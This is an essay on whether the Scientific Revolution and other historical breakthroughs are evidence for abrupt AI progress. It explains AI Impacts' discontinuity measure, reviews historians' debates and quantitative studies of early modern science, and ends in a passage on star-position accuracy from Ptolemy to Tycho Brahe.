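# The Scientific Revolution and other sudden breakthroughs as a guide to abrupt AI progress

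## The argument from past breakthroughs, and how to measure a sudden advance

Science and technology have rarely advanced at an even pace. In 1500, European astronomers still calculated the positions of the planets with a theory Ptolemy had set out in the second century. By 1700, they had Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. Some AI forecasters treat histories like this one as evidence that AI might also barely advance for a long time and then move fast, perhaps with little notice.

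The Scientific Revolution was the change in how Europeans studied nature during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Historians often date its start to 1543, when Nicolaus Copernicus published a theory that put the Sun at the centre of the planets' motions and Andreas Vesalius published an anatomy that drew on dissections of human bodies. Others prefer 1572, when the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe observed a new star in heavens that scholars believed to be unchanging. The usual end point is 1687, when Newton published the *Principia*, which explained falling bodies and planetary orbits with a single law. According to *The Scientific Revolution*, a chapter in an open textbook, educated Europeans had for well over a thousand years relied on Aristotle and other ancient authors for their account of nature and had seen little need to test it. The new scholars observed, experimented and expressed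 their results mathematically. Their break with the past was only partial, since Newton was also an alchemist and medicine changed much more slowly than astronomy. According to the textbook, the practical effects were relatively minor in the seventeenth century but enormous in the long term.

### From past breakthroughs to AI

The argument has five steps:

1. A field stagnates. For a long period, some stated measure of its progress hardly moves.
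2. The people working in it change their method.
3. Progress becomes rapid.
4. AI research resembles such a field.
5. So AI may advance abruptly.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about history, and checking them requires choosing a measure first. "Astronomy stagnated" could mean that star catalogues became no more accurate, or that no one replaced Ptolemy's theory, and one of these might be true without the other. The general pattern does seem to appear elsewhere. A post on how major inventions come about from AI Impacts, a research project that studies what to expect from advanced AI, observes that famous advances often follow lesser-known ones, which in turn often follow a long stagnation. For example, the brightest artificial lights improved slowly from about 1800 to the 1930s, then better lamps and explosive flashes arrived, followed by the laser in 1960. However, the post gives roughly even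 odds that at least one of its proposed patterns is mostly wrong, and its examples came largely from a list of suspected jumps, so they are skewed towards dramatic advances.

Step 4 is more contentious, partly because the resemblance could hold in two ways. Perhaps AI has not yet had a breakthrough like Newton's, and large language models (systems that learn from enormous collections of text to predict what comes next) will never lead to one. Then a change of method lies ahead, which might break the trend. Or perhaps researchers already changed methods when they adopted neural networks with many layers, and the fast period is now. In that case, the history would suggest that progress will continue at its current quick pace, with advances that people can see coming.

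Even a new method need not break the trend. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, argues that leading laboratories have no reason to gamble on a new approach while the old one still converts more computing power into better results. When it stops doing so, they will try the alternatives they already have, and progress will resume from about where it stopped and at about the same rate. Computer chips offer some support, since their performance rose smoothly through several major changes in the underlying technology. But the post also points out that a laboratory could quickly give a new method all the computing power it had built up for the old one. If the new method used that power much more efficiently, the result might be well above the old trend.

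The argument also depends on which historical cases one chooses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios for AI up to 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical analogue. Progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did at around 500 knots after climbing quickly from 1930 to 1960. It might slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s. It might continue at its present pace, like the computing power of chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades. Or it might accelerate, like DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020, when new methods repeatedly made improvement faster than a steady exponential. The OECD considers all four plausible. Someone who begins with the Scientific Revolution has in effect picked the last kind of analogue before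 looking at any evidence about AI. One real case is enough to show that abrupt progress can happen, but estimating how likely it is would also require counting the fields that stagnated, changed their method and then did nothing remarkable, which are much harder to find in history books.

### Why suddenness would matter

A sudden advance would most directly reduce warning time. Hsu noted in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (2015) that a steady rise in AI capabilities could give societies time to adapt, whereas a far more capable system that appeared tomorrow could cause huge problems. Governments already face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), singles out sudden leaps in capability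 as a case in which waiting could make it impossible to limit the damage.

The chance of a sudden jump also affects how to prepare. Estimating when AI will reach human-level ability on its present course is useful if it stays on that course, but of little use if a large jump is likely. In that case, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) suggests researching how people could prepare for a jump or get some warning of it.

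A sudden jump could also concentrate power. When progress is smooth, whoever builds the best system has rivals with systems that are only slightly worse. A jump could leave the leader with no close rivals. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) links large jumps to the possibility that one party gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to prevail over everyone else. That outcome arguably requires a large jump somewhere, so how much effort to spend planning for it depends on how likely such jumps are.

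Rapid progress could be hard to manage even without a sudden jump. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Even if no single advance in that decade were startling, institutions would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each advance.

### Jumps, changes of rate and fast progress on trend

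People call at least three different things "sudden", and the invented figures below show them side by side. Each column gives the level of some measure of progress, such as the best machine's score each year.

| Year | Jump | Change of rate | Fast progress on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 102 | 200 |
| 2 | 104 | 104 | 400 |
| 3 | 154 | 114 | 800 |
| 4 | 156 | 124 | 1,600 |
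| 5 | 158 | 134 | 3,200 |

A jump is a one-time gain far above what the earlier trend predicted. In the table, the level rises by 50 in year 3 and then goes back to gaining 2 a year. A change of rate is a lasting rise in the speed of progress. In that column, the level gains 10 a year instead of 2 from year 3 on. No single year's gain looks dramatic, but if both series continued, they would both reach 164 in year 8, and the series with the change of rate would be ahead after that. The last column doubles every year. Its gains are by far the biggest in the table, but anyone who had noticed the doubling could have predicted all of them.

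A jump and a change of rate can also happen together, as they often did in the technologies that Katja Grace (2020) of AI Impacts reviewed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk, have argued for years over whether AI progress will jump or accelerate along a continuous curve, though both expect it to become very fast.

Statisticians have a standard way to separate a jump from a change of rate. Researchers who review hospital prescribing, for instance, distinguish an immediate change in the level of a trend line from a sustained change in its slope, as in *Systematic Review of Antimicrobial Drug Prescribing in Hospitals*. The usual model is

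Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX + error

where Y is the outcome, T is time counted from the break, and X is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The old slope is β₁, the step up or down is β₂, and the change in slope is β₃. If time runs from year 2 in the table, the jump column has a step of 48 and no change in slope, while the change-of-rate column has no step and a slope that is steeper by 8.

Estimating the slopes before and after a break requires at least two measurements on each side, as *The performance of interrupted time series designs with a limited number of time points* explains for a study of school closures. This makes early warning difficult. An observer in year 3 who sees the level rise from 104 to 154 cannot tell, without a later measurement, whether it will return to gaining 2 a year or keep gaining 50.

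### Counting a jump in years

Jumps in different fields are hard to compare, because a metre of building height and a degree of temperature have no common scale. AI Impacts got round this by converting everything into time. A discontinuity, in its usage, is a jump expressed as the number of years of earlier progress that arrived at once. The calculation, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out, takes the gain since the last data point, works out how long the old trend would have needed to produce it, and subtracts the time that actually passed. When the old trend is a straight line,

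discontinuity = (new level − old level) / past yearly gain − years elapsed

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units and had been gaining 2 a year, then reached 800 five years later. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Many technologies grow by a roughly constant percentage instead. The logarithm of such a quantity rises by the same amount every year, so one can apply the same rule to logarithms:

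discontinuity = ln(new level / old level) / past yearly log rate − years elapsed

The past yearly log rate is ln(old level / starting level) divided by the number of years between the two readings. For a quantity that doubles every year, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. Some big discontinuities mean little, because the earlier data were so sparse or erratic that almost any new point would have fallen off the trend line. A researcher therefore also judged, by eye rather than with a statistical test, whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. If it was, AI Impacts calls the discontinuity robust.

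The formula subtracts the years elapsed, so progress that only brings a field back to its past trend doesn't count as a discontinuity. If nothing happens for a century and then exactly a century's expected progress comes at once, the discontinuity is zero.

In the table above, the jump in year 3 scores 50/2 − 1 = 24 years, and the annual doubling, on the exponential formula, scores zero throughout. The change of rate scores only 10/2 − 1 = 4 years in year 3, well under the threshold, although progress has become permanently five times as fast. If the century of progress in a decade from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* came as a steady tenfold speed-up, yearly readings would first show a discontinuity of 10 − 1 = 9 years, too small to count even as moderate. A single reading at the end of the decade would show one of 100 − 10 = 90 years. The measure works for jumps, but finding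 changes of rate requires looking at the slopes directly.

### What the number depends on

Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity can depend on which reasonable metric is used. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words. Ships needed more than a week, so the cable was a huge discontinuity in the speed of sending short messages. But Grace calculated that a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

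The assumed shape of the earlier trend matters about as much. Suppose the technology that went from 600 to 800 in five years has only one earlier record, a level of 100 from 250 years before it reached 600. A straight line through the two older points rises by 2 a year and gives the discontinuity of 95 years. An exponential curve through the same points has a yearly log growth rate of ln 6 / 250, or about 0.0072, and gives about 35 years.

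The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier vessel. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. Against an exponential trend in those warships, the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years early. But warship sizes followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising and which reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Grace pointed out that it could hardly have been any earlier relative to the trend, since the curve reached infinite size about a decade later. AI Impacts normally considers only straight lines and exponentials, and leans towards exponentials in doubtful cases. That is probably sensible for most technologies, but it makes a steadily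 accelerating trend look like a series of jumps.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on when the trend is taken to start. If a newly found record put the hypothetical technology at 400 only ten years before it reached 600, one might start the trend there. The past rate would then be 20 a year, and the discontinuity would fall from 95 years to 5. The choice also matters for land speed records, which contain no discontinuity of ten years or more when measured against one line through their whole history. AI Impacts found four, of 12 to 25 years, after dividing the same records into several shorter trends. Its rule of thumb is to wait for two surprisingly fast advances in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend. Switching to the new trend sooner would produce fewer discontinuities.

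Discontinuities are harder to judge in AI because the recent trend is already steep. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks that the best models complete half the time grew from a few seconds in 2019 to 2.5 hours in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Against that trend, an overnight leap from 2.5-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working month would be a discontinuity of about three and a half years. To reach the ten-year threshold, the task length would have to multiply by about 145,000 at once, to about 180 years of full-time work. A leap could therefore leave governments and companies with no time to react and still not count as a moderate discontinuity. The thresholds suit technologies that improved slowly for decades. For AI, the number of months between one level and the next is probably more useful.

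Researchers also disagree about what the AI trend is. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a model with two components, the underlying language models and the more recent training that gets them to reason step by step. In this model, much of the recent growth came from reasoning, where gains may soon level off, and growth will stay exponential only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. If the curve is flattening in this way, an advance that exactly matches the seven-month doubling would count as a jump above it.

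A flat trend causes the opposite problem, which affects the Scientific Revolution most. The formula divides by the past rate of progress, so the discontinuity grows without limit as that rate approaches zero. In the example of 600 and 800, a past gain of 2 a year gives 95 years, a gain of 0.2 gives 995, and a gain of 0.02 gives 9,995. If the level had not moved at all, there would be no finite answer. AI Impacts ran into this with things that did not previously exist, and it sets these cases aside. For example, the first scooter of a given model takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is "infinitely many years of progress in one step". A field that has stagnated for a thousand years has a past rate close to zero, so even a modest improvement can count as thousands of years of progress. A small error in the ancient or medieval data can then change the score more than any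 discovery of the seventeenth century could. For such a field, the levels before and after, with their dates, are a better guide than the discontinuity.

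## The seventeenth-century change of method and whether it was sudden

Well into the seventeenth century, European natural philosophers followed Aristotle in teaching that ice is heavier than water and floats only because of its shape. Mathematicians knew the work of Archimedes, which contradicted this claim, and a simple test would have refuted it. But the philosophers were logicians who saw mathematicians as mere calculators, and they did not make the test. The example comes from *The Foundations of the Scientific Revolution*, a post on the blog Merchants and Mechanics that summarizes the historian David Wootton's *The Invention of Science* (2015). For such scholars, studying nature mostly meant interpreting authoritative books. Whether the Scientific Revolution is a precedent for abrupt progress depends partly on how quickly people stopped working this way, and historians have disagreed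 about that for most of a century.

### What investigators began to do differently

William Gilbert's *On the Magnet* (1600) shows several of the new habits. Sailors depended on the compass, but the ancient Greeks had not known of it, so no classical authority stood in the way of experiment. Gilbert began by surveying what others had written about magnetism. He then described his own experiments in enough detail for readers to repeat them, and he hoped they would check his results for themselves rather than defer to an expert.

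Work on the vacuum shows how a planned experiment could settle an argument. Suction pumps could lift water no more than about 10 metres, and no one was sure why. Gaspero Berti filled a long tube with water, sealed it, stood it in a tub and opened the bottom end. The water sank until the column was about 10 metres high, leaving an empty space above it. Giovanni Baliani had proposed that the column stops where its weight balances the weight of the air pressing on the water outside. If so, a column of mercury, which is about 13.6 times as dense as water, should be only about three-quarters of a metre high. Evangelista Torricelli, a follower of Galileo, tried this in 1643, and the mercury settled at about that height. Others repeated the test with wine or carried a mercury column up a mountain, where there is less air pressing down. According to Merchants and Mechanics, more than a hundred people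 independently replicated Torricelli's experiment by 1662.

New instruments let people observe more and report it more precisely. Through his telescope, Galileo saw mountains on the Moon in 1609 and moons around Jupiter in 1610. In about 1593 he had also built a thermoscope, in which expanding air showed that something was getting warmer, but he used it mainly for demonstrations. *Activation and Alignment* (Sticker, 2026) describes how Santorio Santorio, a physician at Padua, added a numerical scale in about 1610 and used the result to measure fevers. Within a few decades, thermometers were standard instruments across Europe. Tycho Brahe's measurements of star positions showed a similar concern for precision.

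Galileo and Torricelli also used mathematics to explain why things move, float or fall. Astronomers had always calculated, but these explanations had been the job of philosophers, who gave them mostly in words. With numbers, people could measure how far a theory was wrong.

Finally, investigators formed organisations to compare results. Scientific societies appeared in France in 1656 and 1666, in Florence in 1657 and in England in 1660. The English one, the Royal Society, took a Latin motto that means roughly "take no man's word for it".

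### Which of these practices were old

Almost every ingredient of the new method existed much earlier. Ibn al-Haytham, working in eleventh-century Egypt, wrote an *Optics* that could have served as a textbook of experimental science. Europeans had it in Latin by about 1230, and a printed edition followed in 1572. *Quantifying the scientific revolution* (de Courson, Thouzeau and Baumard, 2023) reports that 18 complete copies survive from medieval Europe and only one from the Muslim world. Many scholars read the book, but according to Wootton there is no record of any medieval scientist trying to reproduce its findings. They treated it as one more authority to discuss. In the Muslim world, Kamal al-Din did continue Ibn al-Haytham's experimental work, but no one continued it after him.

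The thermometer is an even odder case. Sticker points out that people had all the parts for about 1,500 years before anyone put them together. Hero of Alexandria described the necessary pneumatics in the first century, glassblowers could make narrow tubes, and astronomers and merchants used numerical scales every day. After Galileo built his device, it took about another 17 years for anyone to add a scale.

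Bologna, Paris and Oxford also had universities by 1200, and Europe gained about seventy more by 1500. The printing press dates from the mid-fifteenth century. Of the practices above, only the scientific societies and some of the instruments were new in the seventeenth century. The larger change was that people combined the older practices and began to expect to learn something new by doing so.

Wootton attributes the long delay to medieval scholars having little reason to experiment. They did not work with their hands. They assumed Aristotle had dealt adequately with anything he discussed at length, and they valued eternal truths, such as those of geometry, above facts about particular objects. Aristotle had also taught that natural and artificial things follow different rules, which implied that an apparatus could reveal little about nature. And scholars had hardly any notion of discovery,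 since they believed the ancients had known everything important and that their own task was to recover it.

The evidence for that last point is partly linguistic. According to Wootton, no major European language had a word for finding something new to human knowledge until 1486, when Fernão Dulmo used the Portuguese *descobrir*, "to uncover", in a proposal to look for lands in the west. Words with this meaning appeared in book titles in Dutch by 1524, French by 1553 and English by 1563. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because people can have an idea before they have a single word for it.

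### The case for a sharp break

Alexandre Koyré, a philosopher and historian of science, wrote in 1943 that the Scientific Revolution was perhaps the most profound revolution in thought since the ancient Greeks. He believed the decisive change happened in people's minds. Omodeo explains in *Ideologies of the Scientific Revolution* that, in Koyré's account, thinkers replaced an approximate, qualitative picture of the world with a quantitative one, treated space as geometrical, and came to see the universe as infinite. Koyré gave society and technology no part in this change and even denied that Galileo's physics rested on experiments, a claim Omodeo considers hardly tenable.

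The English historian Herbert Butterfield set out what became the standard list of the revolution's parts in *The Origins of Modern Science* (1949). It included Copernicus's theory, William Harvey's discovery that blood circulates, Francis Bacon's empirical method, René Descartes's view of nature as a machine, the physics of motion and gravity, the first scientific societies and modern chemistry. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson in *Butterfield Speaks of Importance of Scientific*, he complained that people credited the Renaissance with things that appeared only in the seventeenth century. But his own list spans well over two centuries, from Copernicus's theory in 1543 to the reform of chemistry, which Antoine Lavoisier was still planning in 1773.

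In an interview with New Humanist, Wootton gave tighter dates for the invention of modern science, placing it between 1572, when Tycho saw the new star, and 1704, when Newton drew conclusions about light from experiments. Perhaps his best evidence for a sharp break is an earlier episode in geography. Scholars in 1500 believed that earth and water formed two spheres with different centres, and that dry land was the part of the earth's sphere that stuck out of the water. Amerigo Vespucci's popular letter of 1503 reported land on the opposite side of the globe from parts of Eurasia, which this theory ruled out. By 1538, the orthodox view was that land and sea made up a single globe. Wootton calls this the first time since the rise of the universities that a fact had destroyed a philosophical theory.

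The old theory had survived contrary evidence for centuries. It required the known land to be circular, and Dante had noticed in 1320 that it was not. The Earth's shadow on the Moon also suggested a single sphere. Wootton thinks scholars could assume someone had already dealt with these familiar objections, but Vespucci's report was obviously new and kings took it seriously. If he is right, 35 years was enough to overturn a basic belief about the world once evidence arrived that scholars couldn't assume had already been answered.

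### The case against

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist who also studied medieval science, argued that early modern physics grew out of the work of medieval scholars. Anneliese Maier, Marshall Clagett and Edward Grant also argued for continuity. A standard example is impetus, the medieval idea that a thrower gives a stone an internal push that keeps it moving after it leaves the hand. This looks like an ancestor of inertia, the principle that a moving body keeps moving at the same speed in a straight line unless something acts on it. But inertia requires no internal push, so a good deal of thinking still separated the two. A newer version of the argument concerns institutions. Traditional university teaching helped to produce the people who overthrew it, because Galileo, Descartes and Newton built on what it had given them.

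The sociologist Steven Shapin began a 1996 book with the claim that "there was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution", and added that his book was about it. Sticker reads this as an objection to single explanations of the change, not a denial that it happened. Omodeo also observes that Shapin went on to cover the usual authors and themes. A review of Wootton's book in the London Review of Books raises a related doubt about whether science before the revolution was as rigid as the story requires. If that rigidity is exaggerated, the change will look more abrupt than it was.

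Secord, in *Against revolutions* (2024), traces the label "the Scientific Revolution" to the early twentieth century, and in particular to the historian James Harvey Robinson, whose *The Mind in the Making* appeared in 1921. Chapters titled "The Scientific Revolution" then spread through American textbooks used by millions of students. Around 1900, people who spoke of "the" scientific revolution were more likely to mean Darwin's theory or the rise of science-based industry. Secord notes that critics usually question how fast the change was, but he considers the problem more fundamental. His main objection is that the word "revolution" associates scholarly disputes with violence, while drawing attention away from science's part in conquest and environmental destruction. One could accept all of this and still believe that methods changed quickly in the seventeenth century. But the history of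 the label is a reason to distrust the episode's sharp boundaries, since later writers drew them, and some of them wanted a dramatic origin for the modern world.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argued from cases such as Copernicus that long periods of "normal" science alternate with revolutions. A revolution in his sense could involve perhaps a hundred specialists or fewer. Secord writes that the people behind plate tectonics, genomics and AI later described their own work as revolutions of Kuhn's kind. So when an AI researcher announces a paradigm shift, the resemblance to the seventeenth century may come from the researcher's use of Kuhn's vocabulary.

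J. L. Heilbron, a historian of physics, stands between the two camps, accepting that there was a revolution but arguing that it began later and moved faster than people usually say. A later start fits the dates of the scientific societies, which were all founded in 1656 or after. Copernicus came earlier, but very few astronomers accepted his theory as physically true in its first forty years. One could then say that the sixteenth century mostly supplied materials and that the rapid change came when organised groups began to use them.

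Much of the disagreement seems to be about timescales. Wootton's revolution lasted 132 years, and the conventional one, from 1543 to 1687, lasted 144. Either is short compared with the fourteen centuries or so between Ptolemy and Copernicus, but no one lived through the whole of either. Particular changes were much faster. Within 19 years of its first trial, for example, a hundred people had performed Torricelli's experiment. So the episode is decent evidence that a field can change its methods within a few generations after a very long delay, but much weaker evidence that everything can change within a few years.

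### Counting scientists from 1300 to 1850

Arguments from famous examples depend on which examples a historian chooses. To try to avoid this problem, de Courson and colleagues estimated how much science Europe produced between 1300 and 1850 by collecting 22,943 Wikipedia biographies of creative people, from Spain and Portugal to Scandinavia and Russia. These included 6,620 scientists, more than 90% of whom were mathematicians, physicists or astronomers. The other biographies were of writers, philosophers, painters, sculptors and musicians.

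No one can count journal articles for the fourteenth century, so they measured each scientist's importance by three proxies:

- the length of the person's Wikipedia page
- the number of languages in which the person has a page
- the number of other Wikipedia pages that link to it

They took these from the English, French and German Wikipedias, which gave nine indicators, and used a standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, to combine them into one score per person. A country's output in year *y* was then

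output(*y*) = sum of the scores of all its scientists who turned 35 between *y* − 25 and *y* + 25

The age of 35 stands for the peak of a career. Dividing by the population gave output per head.

Output rose throughout the period except for a dip between 1690 and 1730, and output per head also rose. Apart from that dip, both grew at a fairly regular rate, which was no higher in the seventeenth century than before or after. De Courson and colleagues concluded that the Scientific Revolution was more a steady accumulation of discoveries than an acceleration, and that by the seventeenth century this accumulation had reached a level that scholars recognised as unprecedented.

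Even if science had grown at a constant percentage rate, a person living in 1650 would have seen far more new science in a decade than a person living in 1400. People at the time could reasonably have felt that they were living through a revolution, even if progress was only continuing its earlier trend.

Italy, Germany, the United Kingdom and France together produced more than 80% of the European total, but the Netherlands led per head in the seventeenth century and England in the eighteenth. Italy's relative decline began during Galileo's lifetime. The Dutch were much less productive before and after their peak, so it is hard to attribute their success to permanent national traits. Dutch output rose and fell steeply, while the output of Europe as a whole followed something close to a smooth curve.

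de Courson and colleagues made several checks. The pattern stayed about the same when they dropped the English Wikipedia, when they looked separately at the top 10% of scientists and the remaining 90%, and when they excluded people like Goethe, who are famous mainly for other things. They also combined the British Isles, the Netherlands and Belgium into one region of 12.5 million people, to make it comparable with Italy or France. This reduced the lead of the north-west but did not remove it.

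In another count, which went back to the year 500, the Muslim world was the most productive region for much of the Middle Ages, peaking in about 1000 and declining from about 1150. European output began to rise in the eleventh century and caught up per head in about 1350. If this is right, European science had been growing from a very low level for about five centuries when Copernicus published, rather than stagnating for a thousand years.

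### How far to trust the counts

Fame is an imperfect measure of discovery, since a scientist may have a long Wikipedia page because of a trial, a colourful life or a unit of measurement that bears their name. De Courson and colleagues compare their scores with modern citation counts, but a citation usually concerns a particular piece of work. Their proxies also have upper limits. Wikipedia exists in a few hundred languages, so Newton cannot have pages in a thousand times as many languages as a scholar with a page in only one. If a few people in the seventeenth century made extraordinarily large advances, the scores probably understate them.

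The scores also reflect hindsight. Today's editors write more about ideas that led to modern science, and they learned from a century of textbooks that those ideas came from the seventeenth century. This bias should inflate the seventeenth century's scores, which makes the lack of any acceleration more striking. But more documents survive from later periods. If the number of surviving records grew steadily from 1300 to 1850, that growth alone could produce some of the smooth upward trend and might hide a modest change of rate.

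The 50-year window also makes any sudden jump look gradual. Newton turned 35 in 1677, so he counts toward England's output from 1652, when he was nine, until 1702. If everyone who turned 35 after 1600 had suddenly become twice as productive as their predecessors, measured output would have started climbing in 1575 and finished doubling in 1625, adding an average of about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth over that period. A doubling would probably still be visible, but a 10% increase could easily be missed. The study is probably most reliable on lasting changes in the growth rate, which should be easier to detect.

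A more basic problem is that counting notable scientists can miss a change in how science was done. A medieval scholar who wrote an admired treatise is scored on the same scale as Torricelli, who showed how to test an explanation. If the revolution consisted mainly of better ways to test claims, the number of notable scientists might not change much at first. The study also leaves out physicians, so it probably misses much of the work in anatomy by people like Vesalius and Harvey.

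Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2015) found a break in similar data, but in a different century. In *How the medium shapes the message*, they used biographies that appear in more than 15 language editions of Wikipedia, along with a separate set of over 3,000 artists and scientists from printed encyclopaedias. They divided the number of famous people born in each period by the world's population. The rate was flat for about 1,500 years, then rose by more than 50% at around the time printing arrived. This was the only break they found between 500 and 1650, and it disappeared when they looked only at political and religious leaders. But their method represents each stretch of time by its average level, so it may make a gradual rise look like a step. They also argue that new media change who gets into the historical record, so earlier centuries may have had more scientists than were recorded.

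*Growth rates of modern science* (2014) instead counts the works cited in scientific publications since 1980, by the year each cited work appeared. It puts a change of growth phase at about 1750, near the start of the Industrial Revolution. Modern scientists seldom cite anything from the seventeenth century, so the early part of that series probably rests on few works. Still, one of the three counts places the break in the fifteenth century, one places it in the eighteenth, and one shows no break. None of them gives Heilbron much support, and de Courson's team found a dip in the late seventeenth century. For forecasters, the period is therefore probably a poor example of a sudden rise in scientific output. The case for a seventeenth-century break is stronger for methods, which these counts do not measure.

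### Wealth, institutions and people

Any explanation of the Scientific Revolution has to account for where and when it happened. De Courson and colleagues favour wealth as the explanation. They compared countries at 50-year intervals and found that scientific output per head was strongly associated with income per head and with the share of people living in towns, even after allowing for the general rise in these measures over time. Italy, the Netherlands and England each led in science during their own period of greatest prosperity. Perhaps richer societies could support more people with time to study, or security made people more willing to explore. Wealth usually accumulates slowly, so this explanation fits a gradual rise in science better than a sudden one.

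However, they say they have not shown causation. Better political institutions, for example, could have produced both the wealth and the science. Output was also higher where parliaments met more often and where most people were Protestant, and Scandinavia's output was higher than its income would suggest. Religion alone seems unlikely to explain the timing, because both Christian and Islamic societies had productive and unproductive centuries.

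Marxist historians explained the change economically. Boris Hessen argued in 1931 that the economy creates technical problems, which lead to scientific ones. In his account, mechanics advanced because machines were already in use, while the science of heat lagged because steam engines were still rudimentary. Edgar Zilsel argued that early capitalism brought together craftsmen, who had practical skill, and scholars, who had systematic training. This would help explain why people who had long refused to work with their hands began to respect experiments. Omodeo notes that these writers disagreed with Koyré about the causes of modern science but agreed that it began at a particular time and place.

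Universities are a more disputed cause. De Courson and colleagues found no significant link between scientific output and the number of universities per head. But a count of universities doesn't capture who taught in them. Koschnick (2022), in *Spreading the Scientific Revolution in English Universities*, describes how innovative teachers introduced students to the new science while the official curriculum stayed the same. *Teacher-directed scientific change*, which draws on records of 111,242 students at Oxford and Cambridge between 1600 and 1720, concludes that teachers influenced what their students went on to study. Universities, though medieval institutions, could therefore have spread the new method once some of their members had adopted it.

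Academies (organised societies of scholars) probably helped ideas travel. De la Croix, Scebba and Zanardello (2026), in *Flora, Cosmos, Salvatio*, assembled records of 88,792 scholars and linked those who belonged to the same institution at the same time and worked in similar fields. They then simulated an idea spreading through these links like an infection. They set the chance of the idea passing between two linked scholars at 0.45, the value that best fitted where botanic gardens and observatories later appeared. Removing the academies from the simulation notably reduced how far ideas travelled, especially ideas from remote or war-torn places. Removing whole countries, even France or the British Isles, usually made little difference.

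This may seem to conflict with the Wikipedia study, in which the output of neighbouring countries did not predict a country's own output once income was included. But that study weighted neighbours by the distance between capital cities, which is a crude guide to who met whom. The simulation also has weaknesses, since it infers contact from membership lists and nobody observed the ideas spreading. The main scientific societies came after Gilbert, Galileo and Torricelli, so they cannot have started the new method, though they may have kept it going and made it spread faster.

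Sticker thinks that general conditions cannot explain why one person acted and another did not. Thomas Harriot, an English mathematician, observed the same sky as Galileo in 1609 and 1610 with a similar telescope. He made careful notes, told his correspondents and published nothing. Galileo improved his telescope, observed night after night and rushed a book into print within weeks. Sticker proposes that certain investigators pursued a puzzle until they could not tolerate leaving it unsolved, and that their work lasted only where institutions built their standards into permanent posts that people competed for. He believes that these conditions came together in Padua and Venice and later in Oxford and London. The claim about institutions seems plausible, but the claim about investigators is hard to test because the main evidence that people could not tolerate leaving a puzzle unsolved is that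 they kept working on it, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

### Printing and the output of books

Printing is probably the most popular single explanation, and book production clearly sped up after the press arrived. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* reports that Western European output doubled every 104 years when scribes copied books by hand and every 43 years after the press, a rise in growth from about 0.7% to 1.6% a year. The page's summary mistakenly dates the press to 1492. Its background section says that Johannes Gutenberg invented it around 1439, and Buringh and van Zanden's *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009), the source of the figures, places the rise in production after the middle of the fifteenth century and attributes it to cheaper books and wider literacy.

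The data are too coarse to show whether there was also a jump. Each figure is the number of books made in the previous hundred years, and there is only one figure per century before 1500 and one every fifty years afterwards. Using its usual formula, AI Impacts found discontinuities of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550. But it also found discontinuities of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before Gutenberg, and it warns that such numbers may not reflect any abrupt change from one year to the next. The manuscript estimates depend on many corrections for lost books, so even the size of the change in rate is uncertain.

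Printing more books did not automatically improve science, because printers also reproduced old errors. *De sphaera*, Sacrobosco's medieval astronomy textbook, went through many editions. According to *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023), medieval manuscripts of it rarely had more than five illustrations, while early modern editions had 40 to 50. The later editions presented the same Earth-centred universe more clearly. The paper also describes how publishing in Wittenberg, which mixed innovation with tradition, helped make European textbooks more alike over a long period.

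The statistical evidence is mixed as well. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues found that cities that adopted printing before 1500 later produced more famous scientists and artists, but not significantly more political leaders. Prosperous cities might have attracted both printers and scientists, so the researchers used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to predict how early it got a press. This method isolates the effect of printing only if being near Mainz helped scientists in no other way, which is doubtful given the trade routes along the Rhine. De Courson and colleagues found no acceleration in scientific output after the press, and they point out that science did well in ancient Greece without printed books and was not transformed by them in Tang China.

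The best argument for the importance of printing is perhaps that it made claims easier to check, rather than that it increased the total amount of science. When books were copied by hand, scholars couldn't expect to have every relevant text, so one who noticed a problem might assume that some book elsewhere had solved it. Print made Gilbert's survey of earlier work possible and let strangers in different countries repeat an experiment from the same description. But the press had existed for about 150 years when Gilbert published, so although it may have been necessary for the new method to spread, something else must have persuaded people to start checking what they read.

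## Star positions from Ptolemy to Tycho Brahe

In the sixteenth century, Europeans began to check Ptolemy's list of star positions, which they had been using for about 1,400 years. Its typical error was about 25 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The full Moon is about 30 arcminutes across, so stars were often most of a Moon's width from their listed places. By the 1580s, observers in Germany and Denmark had reduced the error to between 1 and 2 arcminutes. This is probably the clearest measured jump of the Scientific Revolution.

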